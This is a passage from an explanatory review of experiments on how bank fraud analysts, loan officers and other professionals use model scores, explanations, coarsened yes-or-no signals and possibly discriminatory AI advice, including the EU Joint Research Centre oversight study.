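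The final column shows how much this ranking depends on the artificial mix of payments. Accuracy at the true fraud rate is

0.15 × share of fraud caught + 0.85 × share of genuine payments accepted.

For analysts with payment data only, that gives 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3% = 77.0%. Analysts who saw any of the three kinds of explanation now score higher than those with data alone, because they declined fewer genuine payments, and most payments are genuine. This assumes analysts would have caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of genuine payments in a realistic sample. They might not have, because people who expect little fraud are slower to suspect it.

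LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in almost 90% of its explanations. A reason that comes up for nearly every payment does little to help an analyst see what is unusual about a particular payment. Analysts rated LIME lower than the other two explanation methods for helping them decide quickly.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test with the same retailer, model and three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen before. Four of the nine researchers worked at Feedzai and most of the others at Carnegie Mellon University. They changed several things at once:

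- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or decline it.
- Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
- The researchers measured money lost as well as accuracy.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations.

To measure money lost, the researchers had to put a price on each kind of mistake. From sales data and conversations with the analysts, they estimated that accepting a fraudulent payment costs the retailer three times its value. This covers the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraudsters. Declining a genuine payment loses the sale half the time, because the customer may try another card. It also carries a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the payment. The cost is therefore

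0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

times the payment's value. If p is the probability of fraud, declining is the better choice when 3p is greater than 0.8(1 − p), so when p is above about 21%. An analyst who waits until fraud is more likely than not will accept far too many bad payments. A bank would need its own figures, because its customers cannot always try another card and it may have to repay victims.

The researchers calculated the share of revenue lost by dividing the total of these costs by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in, including revenue from future purchases.

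| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Passed to a senior analyst | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
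| Score and random reasons | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant reasons | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. But accuracy is a poor measure of their performance here, because someone who accepted every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table. Accepting everything would lose about 13% of revenue if all payments had the same value, so the analysts were earning the retailer money. The score did not clearly reduce the revenue lost, because it helped analysts accept more genuine payments but not catch more fraud.

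Most of the time saved came from analysts passing fewer payments to senior colleagues. The researchers added ten minutes for each payment passed on, and the share passed on fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. They assumed that senior analysts, who may phone the customer, always reach the right answer. The score therefore made analysts less likely to ask for the check that could bring in new information.

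Compared with the score alone, explanations brought no clear improvement in accuracy, money or the number of payments passed on. SHAP added 16 seconds of work per payment, or almost four and a half hours over 1,000 payments, and TreeInterpreter added 14 seconds per payment.

Analysts did about as well with fake explanations as with real ones. Some of the fake explanations were random, meaning plausible facts the software had picked without regard to the score. Others were irrelevant, meaning true but useless facts such as the last digit of the card number. Analysts noticed something was wrong and rated the information much lower, but they did not pass more of these payments to senior colleagues. They saw the fake explanations last, when they may already have learned to ignore explanations.

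The experiment was too small to rule out real harm or benefit. Each condition included 500 payments, of which only about 75 (15%) were fraudulent. Analysts caught about 37 frauds with the score alone and 29 with SHAP. Chance could easily produce that gap, but it would matter a great deal if it were real. All three analysts showed a similar pattern across the conditions, but three were too few to show whether experience affects how people use explanations.

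### Which design changes mattered

In the published version (2024), Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of 2021. They changed so much at once that they could not measure the effect of each change. The reweighted 2021 figures suggest that the realistic fraud rate is enough to explain why analysts' accuracy with payment data alone rose from 62% to almost 77%. The fraud rate does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second, since the score group still had the lowest accuracy in 2021 after reweighting.

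The score group reviewed only 200 payments, so its poor result may have been partly bad luck. If so, explanations seemed to help in 2021 mainly because the researchers compared them with an unusually weak group. In the second experiment, with 500 payments, the score group did well and explanations no longer showed an advantage. The larger sample may therefore have mattered as much as the realistic fraud rate.

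Putting a price on errors changed the conclusion about the score, because the six-point gain in accuracy saved a negligible amount of money. The option to pass payments on also affected the measured speed, because of the ten-minute penalty. The fake explanations did not change any of the other results, but they were needed to show that the content of the real explanations made so little difference.

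### More confidence without better decisions

The analysts in the second experiment felt more confident when they saw explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence after each payment. They chose the highest rating for 12% of payments with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. LIME also had the largest revenue loss, although the differences in loss could be due to chance. Practice might explain some of the rise in confidence, since explanations came after the other stages, but confidence fell again when the analysts saw the fake reasons.

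These tests used payments from 2019 and explanation methods that were already standard then. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Feedzai, ran a larger test with newer software. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw each case with one of the eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation. The order was random, so practice is unlikely to explain the differences.

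No version improved the participants' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Developers often choose between explanations using technical measures of quality, such as how few facts an explanation relies on and how closely it reflects the model. In this study, those measures did not reliably predict which explanations people found clear or useful. A bank therefore cannot choose an explanation tool from its technical scores alone, or from a survey of whether staff like it.

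The analysis combined fraud cases with cases from four public datasets, including credit and maternal health, and some participants were not professionals. It is therefore weaker evidence about fraud teams than one might expect from the number of reviews, but its results are in the same direction as the earlier experiment's.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the extra confidence as a risk of automation bias, but it is not automation bias in itself, because a person can feel surer and still make the same decisions. It would become harmful if confident staff stopped checking the evidence or asking for a second opinion. In the 2022 experiment, analysts who saw real explanations did not pass on fewer payments than those who saw the score alone, so their confidence had not led them to seek fewer second opinions.

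### Why loan evaluators benefited more than fraud analysts

The fraud analysts were probably looking at the same signals as the model, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They could see details such as the delivery address and the customer's device, but had only about a minute and no contact with the customer. The loan evaluators may not have had more data than the algorithm either, but they could use their knowledge of everyday life to interpret facts about someone's shopping, travel and phone use. The public accounts don't include how long evaluators spent on each application, though reading 70 facts would take some time.

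This advantage can disappear. In another microloan experiment listed on Lu's page, by Dhillon, Gao, Zhang and Lu, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 applications while the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write them. When 15–30% had done so, evaluators approved more good borrowers and defaults did not change. When 60–75% had done so, the applications began to sound alike, evaluators made less effort and became more cautious, and the loan portfolio got worse.

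The two groups also reviewed different kinds of cases. The retailer's model decided about 85% of payments automatically and mainly sent analysts payments with middling scores. Explanations of these scores are more likely to be mixed, with some facts suggesting fraud and others suggesting a legitimate payment. In the loan experiment, contradictory reasons were a useful sign that the algorithm had made a mistake. Mixed reasons may be too common among uncertain payments to help analysts spot mistakes.

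The costs of error also differed. In both settings, explanations seem to have made staff less likely to refuse a loan or payment. The loan evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers, which accounted for most of their improvement. The fraud analysts declined about 14% of payments with explanations and 17% with the score alone. Accepting the extra payments saves the retailer money only if more than about 79% of them are genuine, because a missed fraud costs it almost four times as much as wrongly declining a genuine payment of the same size.

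A bank's card-fraud team works much like the retailer's analysts, so feature lists are unlikely to help it much. The retailer's analysts wanted instead to know how the highlighted facts had related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details so they could work faster. They also said that they normally get feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not provide. They might learn to use explanations better over several months, but no one in these studies tested that.

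Credit analysts working on a complicated file are more like the microloan evaluators than the fraud analysts, but many banks send them cases where explanations aren't useful. A summary of Lu and Zhang's study suggests leaving borderline applications to the model and having people look for its errors in cases without a clear pattern. German lenders do roughly the opposite, sending yellow-light cases to an analyst and expecting advisers to follow the red and green lights. A bank could test the alternative cheaply by giving analysts a random sample of red-light applications, with the full file and the model's reasons, and recording how the loans they approve turn out.

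## Simpler scores, training and staff alertness

A bank can hide a model's exact score and tell the loan officer only whether it is above a cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with loan staff in the United States. The staff made better decisions with a yes or no than with the model's exact estimate, even though the yes or no contains less information.

### How hiding detail can help

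Suppose an officer reads an application and estimates a 40% chance of repayment, while the model estimates 55%. Suppose also that wrongly approving an applicant costs the bank as much as wrongly rejecting one, so the officer should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. If the model has already used every fact in the file and the officer knows nothing else about the applicant, the officer should accept the 55% estimate and approve the application.

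An over-cautious officer splits the difference,

(40 + 55) / 2 = 47.5%,

and rejects. The officer has treated two readings of the same file as if they were independent opinions. A short time in the current job, for example, has already lowered the model's estimate, and the officer then counts it again.

Now suppose the system says only that the applicant's score is above 50. The officer can't tell a 51 from a 99, so they have to rely on the average score of applicants above 50. If that average is 80%, the officer's estimate becomes (40 + 80) / 2 = 60%, and the officer approves. The message is true, and the decision is now correct even though the officer still gives the model too little weight.

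The same message can spoil other decisions. Suppose the model scores an applicant at 95% and the officer scores the same applicant at 15%. If the officer sees the exact score, their estimate becomes 55% and they approve the application. If they see only a yes, it becomes 47.5% and they reject it. Hiding the score therefore helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils.

Much depends on where the bank puts the cut-off. The applicant who scored 55% would get a no with a cut-off of 70%, while an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying would get a yes with a cut-off of 30%. Dreyfuss and Hoong use the score at which the model's estimate alone would justify approval, which they call the AI-only boundary. This is the break-even chance of repayment, L / (G + L), where G is what a repaid loan earns and L is what a default loses. When G and L are equal, the boundary is 50%. For the bank loan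 in the earlier example, which earned 300 or lost 4,700, it is 94%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that this boundary is close to the best single cut-off under two conditions. Small changes in the cut-off must have little effect on who follows the advice, and the cases in which officers follow it must be fairly typical of all cases. Both conditions are plausible because few people would treat a cut-off of 52 differently from one of 50, and officers ignore the advice mainly when they have a very strong opinion of the applicant.

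### Five ways of showing a score

In October 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors (the paper's introduction says 150) with an average of 12 years' experience. About a third had worked at a bank or credit union. The participants judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and earned a fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct decision. A decision was correct if they approved someone who had repaid on time or rejected someone who had not.

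Each participant decided ten cases in each of five conditions, in random order. In one, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw the model's probability of repayment. In the other three, they saw whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and probability | 69.8% |
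| Application and yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-off beat the full probability by 4 percentage points and the application alone by 6. Participants also decided about 7% faster with it than with the full probability, saving around three seconds per case. The other two cut-offs were no better than the full probability, so simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

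The size of the gain over the full probability is uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points based on the standard error. The gain fell to 2.9 points when the researchers adjusted for which applications people happened to see.

Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom participants would otherwise have rejected, as in the example above. Participants tended to follow the yes-or-no recommendation when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. Outside that range, they mostly kept their own view.

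At the end, participants were asked which kind of help they wanted, and 69 chose the probability, 45 chose a yes or no, and 35 chose no help. Half of those who had done best with one of the yes-or-no signals chose the probability. Ten cases per condition are too few to show reliably what suits each person, but the choices suggest that a bank should not rely on staff preferences to choose a display.

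### Differences between employees

Men and women were about equally accurate without the model. The yes-or-no output with a 50% cutoff raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6. Less experienced participants started 8 points behind their more experienced colleagues and closed about half of that gap with the model's help. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute both patterns to differences in willingness to rely on the model. Relying on it was nearly always the right policy in this experiment, so the results don't show that women or experienced officers are worse at using models. Their caution could be an advantage at a lender where staff have information the model lacks.

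Because of these differences, the researchers estimated a separate cut-off for each person. An officer who is reluctant to approve anyone might do better with a cut-off of 70%, because a yes is then stronger evidence for approving. Their statistical model kept the cut-off at 50% for 55% of participants, raised it to 70% for 30% of them and lowered it to 30% for the other 15%. It predicted a further gain of 2.5 points on average.

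That gain is predicted from fewer than ten usable decisions per person in each condition. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial to test it with 200 to 300 loan staff between April and June 2025. Half would get personal cut-offs, and the rest would get either the 50% cut-off or another signal that had done well in the trial's first stage. The registration contains no results. A bank copying the method would have to check that it complies with employment law, because the estimates use employees' personal characteristics as well as their past decisions.

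### When staff know something the model does not

The model alone would have been right on 82% of these cases, 8 points better than participants in the best condition. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time. A lender that cared only about accuracy on these files would have done better using the model without the participants. The yes-or-no answer worked by getting people to defer to a model that already had all the information they had.

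Dreyfuss and Hoong chose this setting because, they argue, models increasingly have all the information staff have. They say they are running further experiments in which people have private information, such as an interview with the applicant. Until those results are available, the finding applies best to an underwriter who works from the same information the model uses, like the staff at the American car-loan company, and much less to a business banker who visits customers.

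Hiding the score makes it harder for employees to use extra information correctly. Suppose an officer learns something that raises an applicant's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, and the cut-off is 50%. If the model's estimate was 45%, the officer should now approve. If it was 10%, the officer should still reject. A plain no, like the German adviser's red light, does not distinguish these cases. A bank could show the yes or no first and reveal the exact score when an officer reports new information, but the experiment did not test this.

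The stakes and the mix of cases were also unusual. Participants saw only a few facts, such as income, age, time in the current job and three outside credit scores. A wrong decision cost them ten cents and had no effect on their careers. About a third of the applicants had not repaid on time, and both kinds of error counted equally. If the bank in the earlier example copied the 50% cut-off, it would advise staff to approve an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying. That loan would lose an average of 1,700 (0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 4,700).

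Evidence on simpler signals is less favourable outside lending. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied people who checked facts online with a model's help. They also gave the model's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, coarser predictions did not help these fact-checkers. But those predictions gave the average score within a range, which may push people less than a yes or no, and the participants were not professionals.

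*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that, in theory, a well-chosen coarse signal can sometimes lead a biased person to the best decision. But biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable.

### What training can add

A bank could instead train staff to weigh the score properly, but there is little evidence that this works. None of the lending and fraud experiments described so far randomly assigned some staff to practise on a model's known errors or to receive regular feedback on how their overrides turned out.

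Basic instruction does not seem to be enough. Before the main cases, Dreyfuss and Hoong gave every participant ten practice decisions and told them how well they had done. They also explained how many applicants repay, how the model was built and how accurate it is. Participants could reopen this information at any time. But seeing the model's full probability did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the application alone. Because everyone got the briefing, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

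Two field experiments come close to testing the effect of instruction. ASU News reports that loan evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did better when encouraged to assess the algorithm's advice critically. But the researchers varied what evaluators could see, so the results cannot be attributed to the encouragement. The slider trial gave suppliers the slider and encouragement together, so the effect of encouragement alone is unknown.

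In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) isolated the effect of feedback about bias in an experiment in Egypt. She asked 720 microfinance loan officers to judge past applications with randomly assigned male or female names. Officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name, and the gap was mostly in loans that later defaulted or looked weak. Some officers were first told their scores on a test of how quickly they associated men with careers and women with family, but this did not appear to reduce the gap. Higher pay for correct decisions eliminated the gap, and officers spent longer on the applications.

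Officers learned about their mental associations from the test score, but not which loans they had misjudged, so the result does not rule out other kinds of feedback. In a second round, Jung gave some officers recommendations from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These officers screened loans better than those without recommendations. Letting officers ask the chatbot questions did not help further. Officers who could ask questions were more likely to follow its mistaken approvals when the applicant had a man's name, although the chatbot's advice did not depend on the name. They also expressed more disagreement with its mistaken approvals of women. More contact with a model therefore does not by itself teach people when to distrust it.

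Reviewing research on other kinds of decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude that training against biased reasoning usually fails unless it is very extensive, such as a course in statistics, and that any benefit tends to be limited to the subject people trained on. They mention some successes, including training against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They are proposing an alternative to training, so they have some reason to stress its weaknesses.

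BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that people making hiring decisions used an AI tool better when it showed ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final choice did not help. Separate ratings give a recruiter more information about the candidate, while a more exact probability gives a loan officer only a measure of the model's confidence, which may explain the apparent conflict with the loan experiment.

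### Feedback and practice on old cases

In lending, feedback from daily work is slow and never covers rejected applicants. Staff can learn faster from old files, because the lender already knows how those loans turned out. A trainer could collect cases in which the model was wrong and ask staff to find the warning signs. But if the practice set contains too many model errors, staff will learn to override the model too often.

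Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of the cases a model gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. In a practice set with 50 of each, the sign appears in 30 wrong cases and 5 right ones, so overriding whenever it appears is correct 86% of the time. If the model is wrong on only 50 of 1,000 cases at work, the same rule would correct 30 errors and create 95, a net loss of 65 correct decisions.

Staff should therefore learn to treat such a sign as a reason to investigate. A good training exercise would either use the normal mix of cases or tell staff the true error rate. It would also score staff on the errors they create as well as those they correct. A bank could test the training by giving it to a random half of its officers first, then comparing the two halves on the same old files a few months later.

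### Why reviewers stop checking

Training may show staff how to find a model's errors, but they also have to keep looking for them. If a proper check takes four minutes and the model is wrong on one case in 20, a reviewer who misses nothing will find an error about every 80 minutes of checking. If the model improves until it is wrong on one case in 200, the reviewer will find one about every 13 hours. Accepting the model's recommendation without checking will then almost always give the same result, so even a conscientious employee may start to skim.

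Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out this problem in a formal model. As a system improves, people have less reason to make an effort, so a better system can lead to worse combined results. For example, suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, and alert staff correct 90 of its errors but create 20 new ones, for a total of 920 correct decisions. A better model is right on 900, but staff trust it and correct only 10 errors, so the total falls to 910. A model that is right on 950 would exceed both totals even if nobody checked its decisions.

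Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, so this evidence comes from hiring. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés, and a randomly selected group received an algorithm's recommendations. The task, according to a description quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), was to judge applicants' mathematical ability. The researcher could check the recruiters' answers against the applicants' true scores from an international test of adult skills.

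Recruiters with a better algorithm did worse than those with a weaker one, according to an account in Big Think. They spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

The comparison is between two groups who both had an algorithm's help, so it does not show that banks should buy worse models. An employer also needs to know how well the better algorithm would have done alone. If it would have beaten both groups, it might be sensible to drop the human review. The recruiters also could not talk to applicants, whereas a loan officer who can make a phone call has more to contribute by staying alert.

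The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues show the same loss of effort from one case to the next, working less when the model gave a confident prediction. This is reasonable if confident predictions are usually right, but it means that human review is weakest when a model is confident and wrong. It also casts some doubt on whether the three seconds that loan staff saved with a yes or no were a benefit. They may have spent less time puzzling over a number, which is harmless, or less time reading the application, which would matter if it contained something the model had missed.

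*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), an article in *American Banker*, reports that bank leaders and industry observers fear "automation complacency", in which bored workers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Their concern doesn't show how often this happens. A trial registered by Su (2025), *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, could provide better evidence. It gives a random group of a bank's loan officers an AI assistant to examine when they follow accurate and inaccurate advice. The trial was due to run until the end of September 2026.

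### Planted test cases

To keep reviewers looking for errors, a bank can give them more to find by mixing test cases into the normal queue, each with a mistake that a careful reviewer should catch. If a model is wrong on 5 of 1,000 cases, adding 20 flawed test cases raises the error rate from one in 200 to about one in 41. The bank also learns how many of the added mistakes its staff catch. It can't calculate a catch rate from ordinary cases, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed.

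This reasoning is sound, but it has little support from trials with bank staff. The planted flaws have to be detectable and resemble the model's real mistakes, or staff will learn to spot artificial ones instead. A payslip that contradicts the income on the form is a better test than an old loan that defaulted because the borrower later fell ill, since the officer could not have predicted the illness from the file. Some planted cases should look odd but be legitimate, so that the bank notices if staff start overriding everything.

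A few planted test cases give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. If a whole team catches 280 of 400, the range narrows to about 65% to 74%. Banks should use planted cases to judge the review process before they use them to judge employees, especially if pay or promotion depends on the result.

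Planted cases work well for fraud analysts and underwriters who work only from a screen. They are much harder to use with loan officers who meet or telephone applicants, because there is no real applicant to meet or call. A second officer could instead review a random sample of these loan officers' real cases without seeing the first decision.

Staff may also notice a problem without acting on it. In the fraud experiment with fake explanations, analysts rated the fake reasons as poor but did not pass more of those payments to senior colleagues. A planted case should therefore count as caught only if the reviewer acts on it.

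### Rotation, workload and deliberate delays

Rotating staff between tasks might relieve boredom, though the studies of lenders offer little direct evidence that it does. Hertzberg and colleagues studied a bank that rotated borrowers between officers, which made officers' reports more honest because a successor would see the file. That benefit comes from being checked and may have nothing to do with alertness. Rotation can also cause a bank to lose soft information if a new officer has to get to know each business from the beginning. Rotation is safer in an alert queue, where analysts rarely know the customer, than in small-business lending.

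There is more evidence for limiting workloads. Officers at the American credit union made poorer use of soft information on their busiest days, and those at the Zhejiang lender seem to have done somewhat worse at peak hours. *Attention constraints and financial inclusion* argues that tighter limits on loan officers' attention widen the gap in access to credit between applicants of high and low social status. This can happen even when officers are doing what is best for the lender. An officer with ten minutes left may sensibly spend them on the applicant who looks most likely to qualify, so a sound applicant who looks weak on paper never gets a proper review.

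The studies of the credit union and the Zhejiang lender compared busy and quiet periods rather than randomly assigning workloads. They also examined overload rather than boredom. A reviewer with 20 cases a day has time to check each one, but will still find almost nothing wrong if the model is good. A bank that cuts workloads without giving staff anything to find may spend more without making them more attentive.

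Some banks are considering a slower process instead. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that research by MIT and Commonwealth Bank of Australia concluded that "beneficial friction" helps staff avoid relying too heavily on AI. A bank could add friction by making officers record their own decision before they see the recommendation, as the evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did. That takes extra time on every case, so it makes most sense where staff have information the model lacks. An underwriter who sees only what the model has already used would spend that time on a judgment the bank should usually ignore.

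## Bank professionals given discriminatory advice: the European Commission experiment

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI used in lending, partly so that a person can stop a system from discriminating. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether people do this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 in banking and 706 in human resources.

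### Lending in a trust game

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as loan applicants in what economists call a trust game. A loan of 100 points, worth 4.30 euros, would grow to 300 points, and each applicant had to say how much of the 300 they would return, if any. They returned an average of 108 points.

The bankers then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. They could see each person's gender, age group, nationality (German or Italian), education, income and "interview" score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The researchers paid each banker whatever one of the chosen applicants had returned, usually a few euros. The human-resources staff did a similar task, in which they hired people to add up numbers and earned more if the person they hired got more sums right.

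The applicants were real people playing a game for real money, not applying for bank loans. Borrowers in this game can always repay and only have to decide whether to, while many real borrowers default because they lose a job or a customer. The bankers' experience of who defaults may therefore have been of little use. The bankers also had to choose one applicant from each pair, whereas a bank can approve both or neither.

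### Two versions of the advice

The researchers used the applicants' answers to train a model to predict who would be among the 30% who returned the most. One version, which they called generic, used all six facts about each applicant. The other, which they called fair, left out gender and nationality. They had first tried to correct the bias by giving some training cases more weight, but could not make this work for gender and nationality at the same time.

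The researchers assigned 241 bankers to the generic advice, 239 to the fair advice and 225 to no advice. Bankers with advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, all on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The generic lending model gave higher grades to men than to women and to Germans than to Italians. It treated gender as very important and nationality as less important.

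The researchers told participants who received the generic advice that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and checked that they understood. Real reviewers seldom get such a clear warning, so the experiment gave human oversight a good chance of working.

The fair model was fair only in that it did not use gender or nationality. Income was the most important factor in its lending recommendations. If women earn less than men, a model like this can still recommend fewer women for loans. Experts at a workshop held by the researchers questioned whether leaving out sensitive information is enough to make a model fair.

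### Did people follow the advice?

Public accounts of the results seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice, which could give the impression that they usually followed both. The website Pulse Z reported that people often ignore AI's suggestions, and that supervisors in this study tended to dismiss fair recommendations and trust their gut instead.

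The measured rate supports the early account. Even when one applicant was graded two levels higher overall than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was about the same for fair and generic advice. The 55% figure combines bankers with human-resources staff, though bankers reported relying on the advice somewhat less. The team's conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, gives 55% as the rate for all cases, not only the strongest recommendations.

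Suppose a share *a* of participants always follow the advice, and the rest ignore it and agree with it half the time by chance. The rate of following is then

a + (1 − a) / 2.

For this to equal 55%, *a* must be 10%. This is the result we would expect if one person in ten followed the advice blindly and the other nine ignored it. Even 10% may overstate the advice's influence, because some recommended applicants had high incomes or other qualities that participants liked anyway. The advice did have some effect, since a better grade still made people more likely to choose an applicant after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' characteristics.

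Participants made so little use of either version of the advice that a difference between the two would have been hard to detect. Equal rates of following are therefore weak evidence that people cannot tell fair advice from unfair advice. The participants' ratings are stronger evidence, because people with the generic advice rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, despite the warning. How much people said they relied on the advice was also unrelated to how often they followed it, so a bank should not depend on staff surveys to measure how often staff follow advice.

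The bankers would have earned more by following either version.

| Advice to bankers | Points returned by the applicants they chose | Points returned by the applicants the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Generic | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 |

On a loan of 100 points, following the generic advice would have roughly doubled the profit, from 9.8 points to 19.8, which suggests algorithm aversion. But the researchers trained the models on the same group of applicants whom the bankers later judged and did not test them on anyone else, so the models would probably have done less well with new applicants. The generic model's 4.9-point advantage over the fair one, which appears to be the profit lost by ignoring gender and nationality, is uncertain for the same reason.

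### Effects on women and Italians

Bankers without advice showed no clear preference by gender or nationality. Across both professions, however, participants without advice chose the woman in about 54% of mixed-gender pairs, after adjustment for other differences. This preference probably came mainly from the hiring task.

Gaudeul and colleagues report how the advice changed these preferences only for the two professions combined. With the fair advice, the preference for women disappeared, which is the basis for the study's often-repeated finding that fair AI reduces gender bias. But that bias was against men, and bankers had not clearly shown it, so the finding may not apply to lending.

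The generic advice moved choices towards men. The report's summary and a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describe the result as discrimination against women, but the report's detailed results show that discrimination only among male participants. In either case, human oversight did not keep the model's bias towards men out of the decisions.

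A few people blindly following the model can produce such a shift. Suppose people choose the woman in 54% of mixed pairs, and one in ten then starts following a model that always recommends the man. The woman's share falls to 0.9 × 54%, or about 49%.

The generic advice also made participants less likely to choose Italians, although the report contradicts itself on whether German or Italian participants changed more. The fair advice, which ignored nationality, did not reduce nationality bias. German participants were less likely to choose Italians both without advice and with the fair advice.

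The researchers also tested a theory by T. A. Khan that fair advice could make discrimination worse. Suppose a banker prefers men and lends to a woman only if her chance of repaying is at least two percentage points higher than a man's. The woman's true chance is 96% and the man's is 95%. Without a model, the banker might misjudge them as 97% and 94% and choose the woman. An accurate model would show that the gap is only one point, and the banker would choose the man.

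The experiment found no sign of this. The preferences participants stated beforehand influenced their choices about equally with and without advice. But the experiment was a weak test of the theory, because people who mostly ignore a model cannot use it to discriminate more precisely.

### Company policy and reasons for overriding

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, seven of whom later joined workshops. The report's tables are inconsistent on whether four or nine of the 13 worked in banking. Interviewees generally put their employer's policy before their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of company strategy. One asked whether the AI should take the applicant's side or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Someone who thinks this way is unlikely to override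 a discriminatory model that is also more profitable, as the generic model appeared to be.

Interviewees were happy for AI to process data but doubted that it could judge soft qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. One said staff could depart from a suggested risk rating if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view. Others wanted to know more about an applicant's circumstances, such as whether they were married or lived in social housing. These facts might help explain a borrower's finances, but using them could disadvantage particular groups.

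Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. In the experiment, they could not speak to applicants or find out who had repaid. The reasons they gave for overriding therefore reflect their normal work more than their choices in the experiment, where they had no information that the model lacked.

### Reviewing cases the model is unsure about

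Many banks focus human review on cases where the model is uncertain, as German lenders do with the yellow light. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this under UK law. With selective abstention, the employee decides without seeing the uncertain prediction. With selective friction, the employee sees the prediction with a yellow flag. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis and contains no experiment.

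Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and falls to 0 when p is 0% or 100%. A bank that flags every case with an entropy above 0.9 will flag applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is between about 32% and 68%.

That makes sense for a lender that approves anyone above 50%. But the bank in the earlier example needs a 94% chance of repayment, where entropy is only about 0.33. On its usual terms, it should clearly reject all the flagged applicants, while the close decisions around 94% would have no flag. It should flag cases near its break-even point instead.

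Once a recommendation has a flag, the employee can agree with it or reverse it. This gives four cases, each of which can be good or bad for the applicant's group.

| Uncertain recommendation | Employee's decision | How it could help | How it could discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Agrees and refuses the loan | Avoids a loan the borrower could not repay | Lets the model's bias through |
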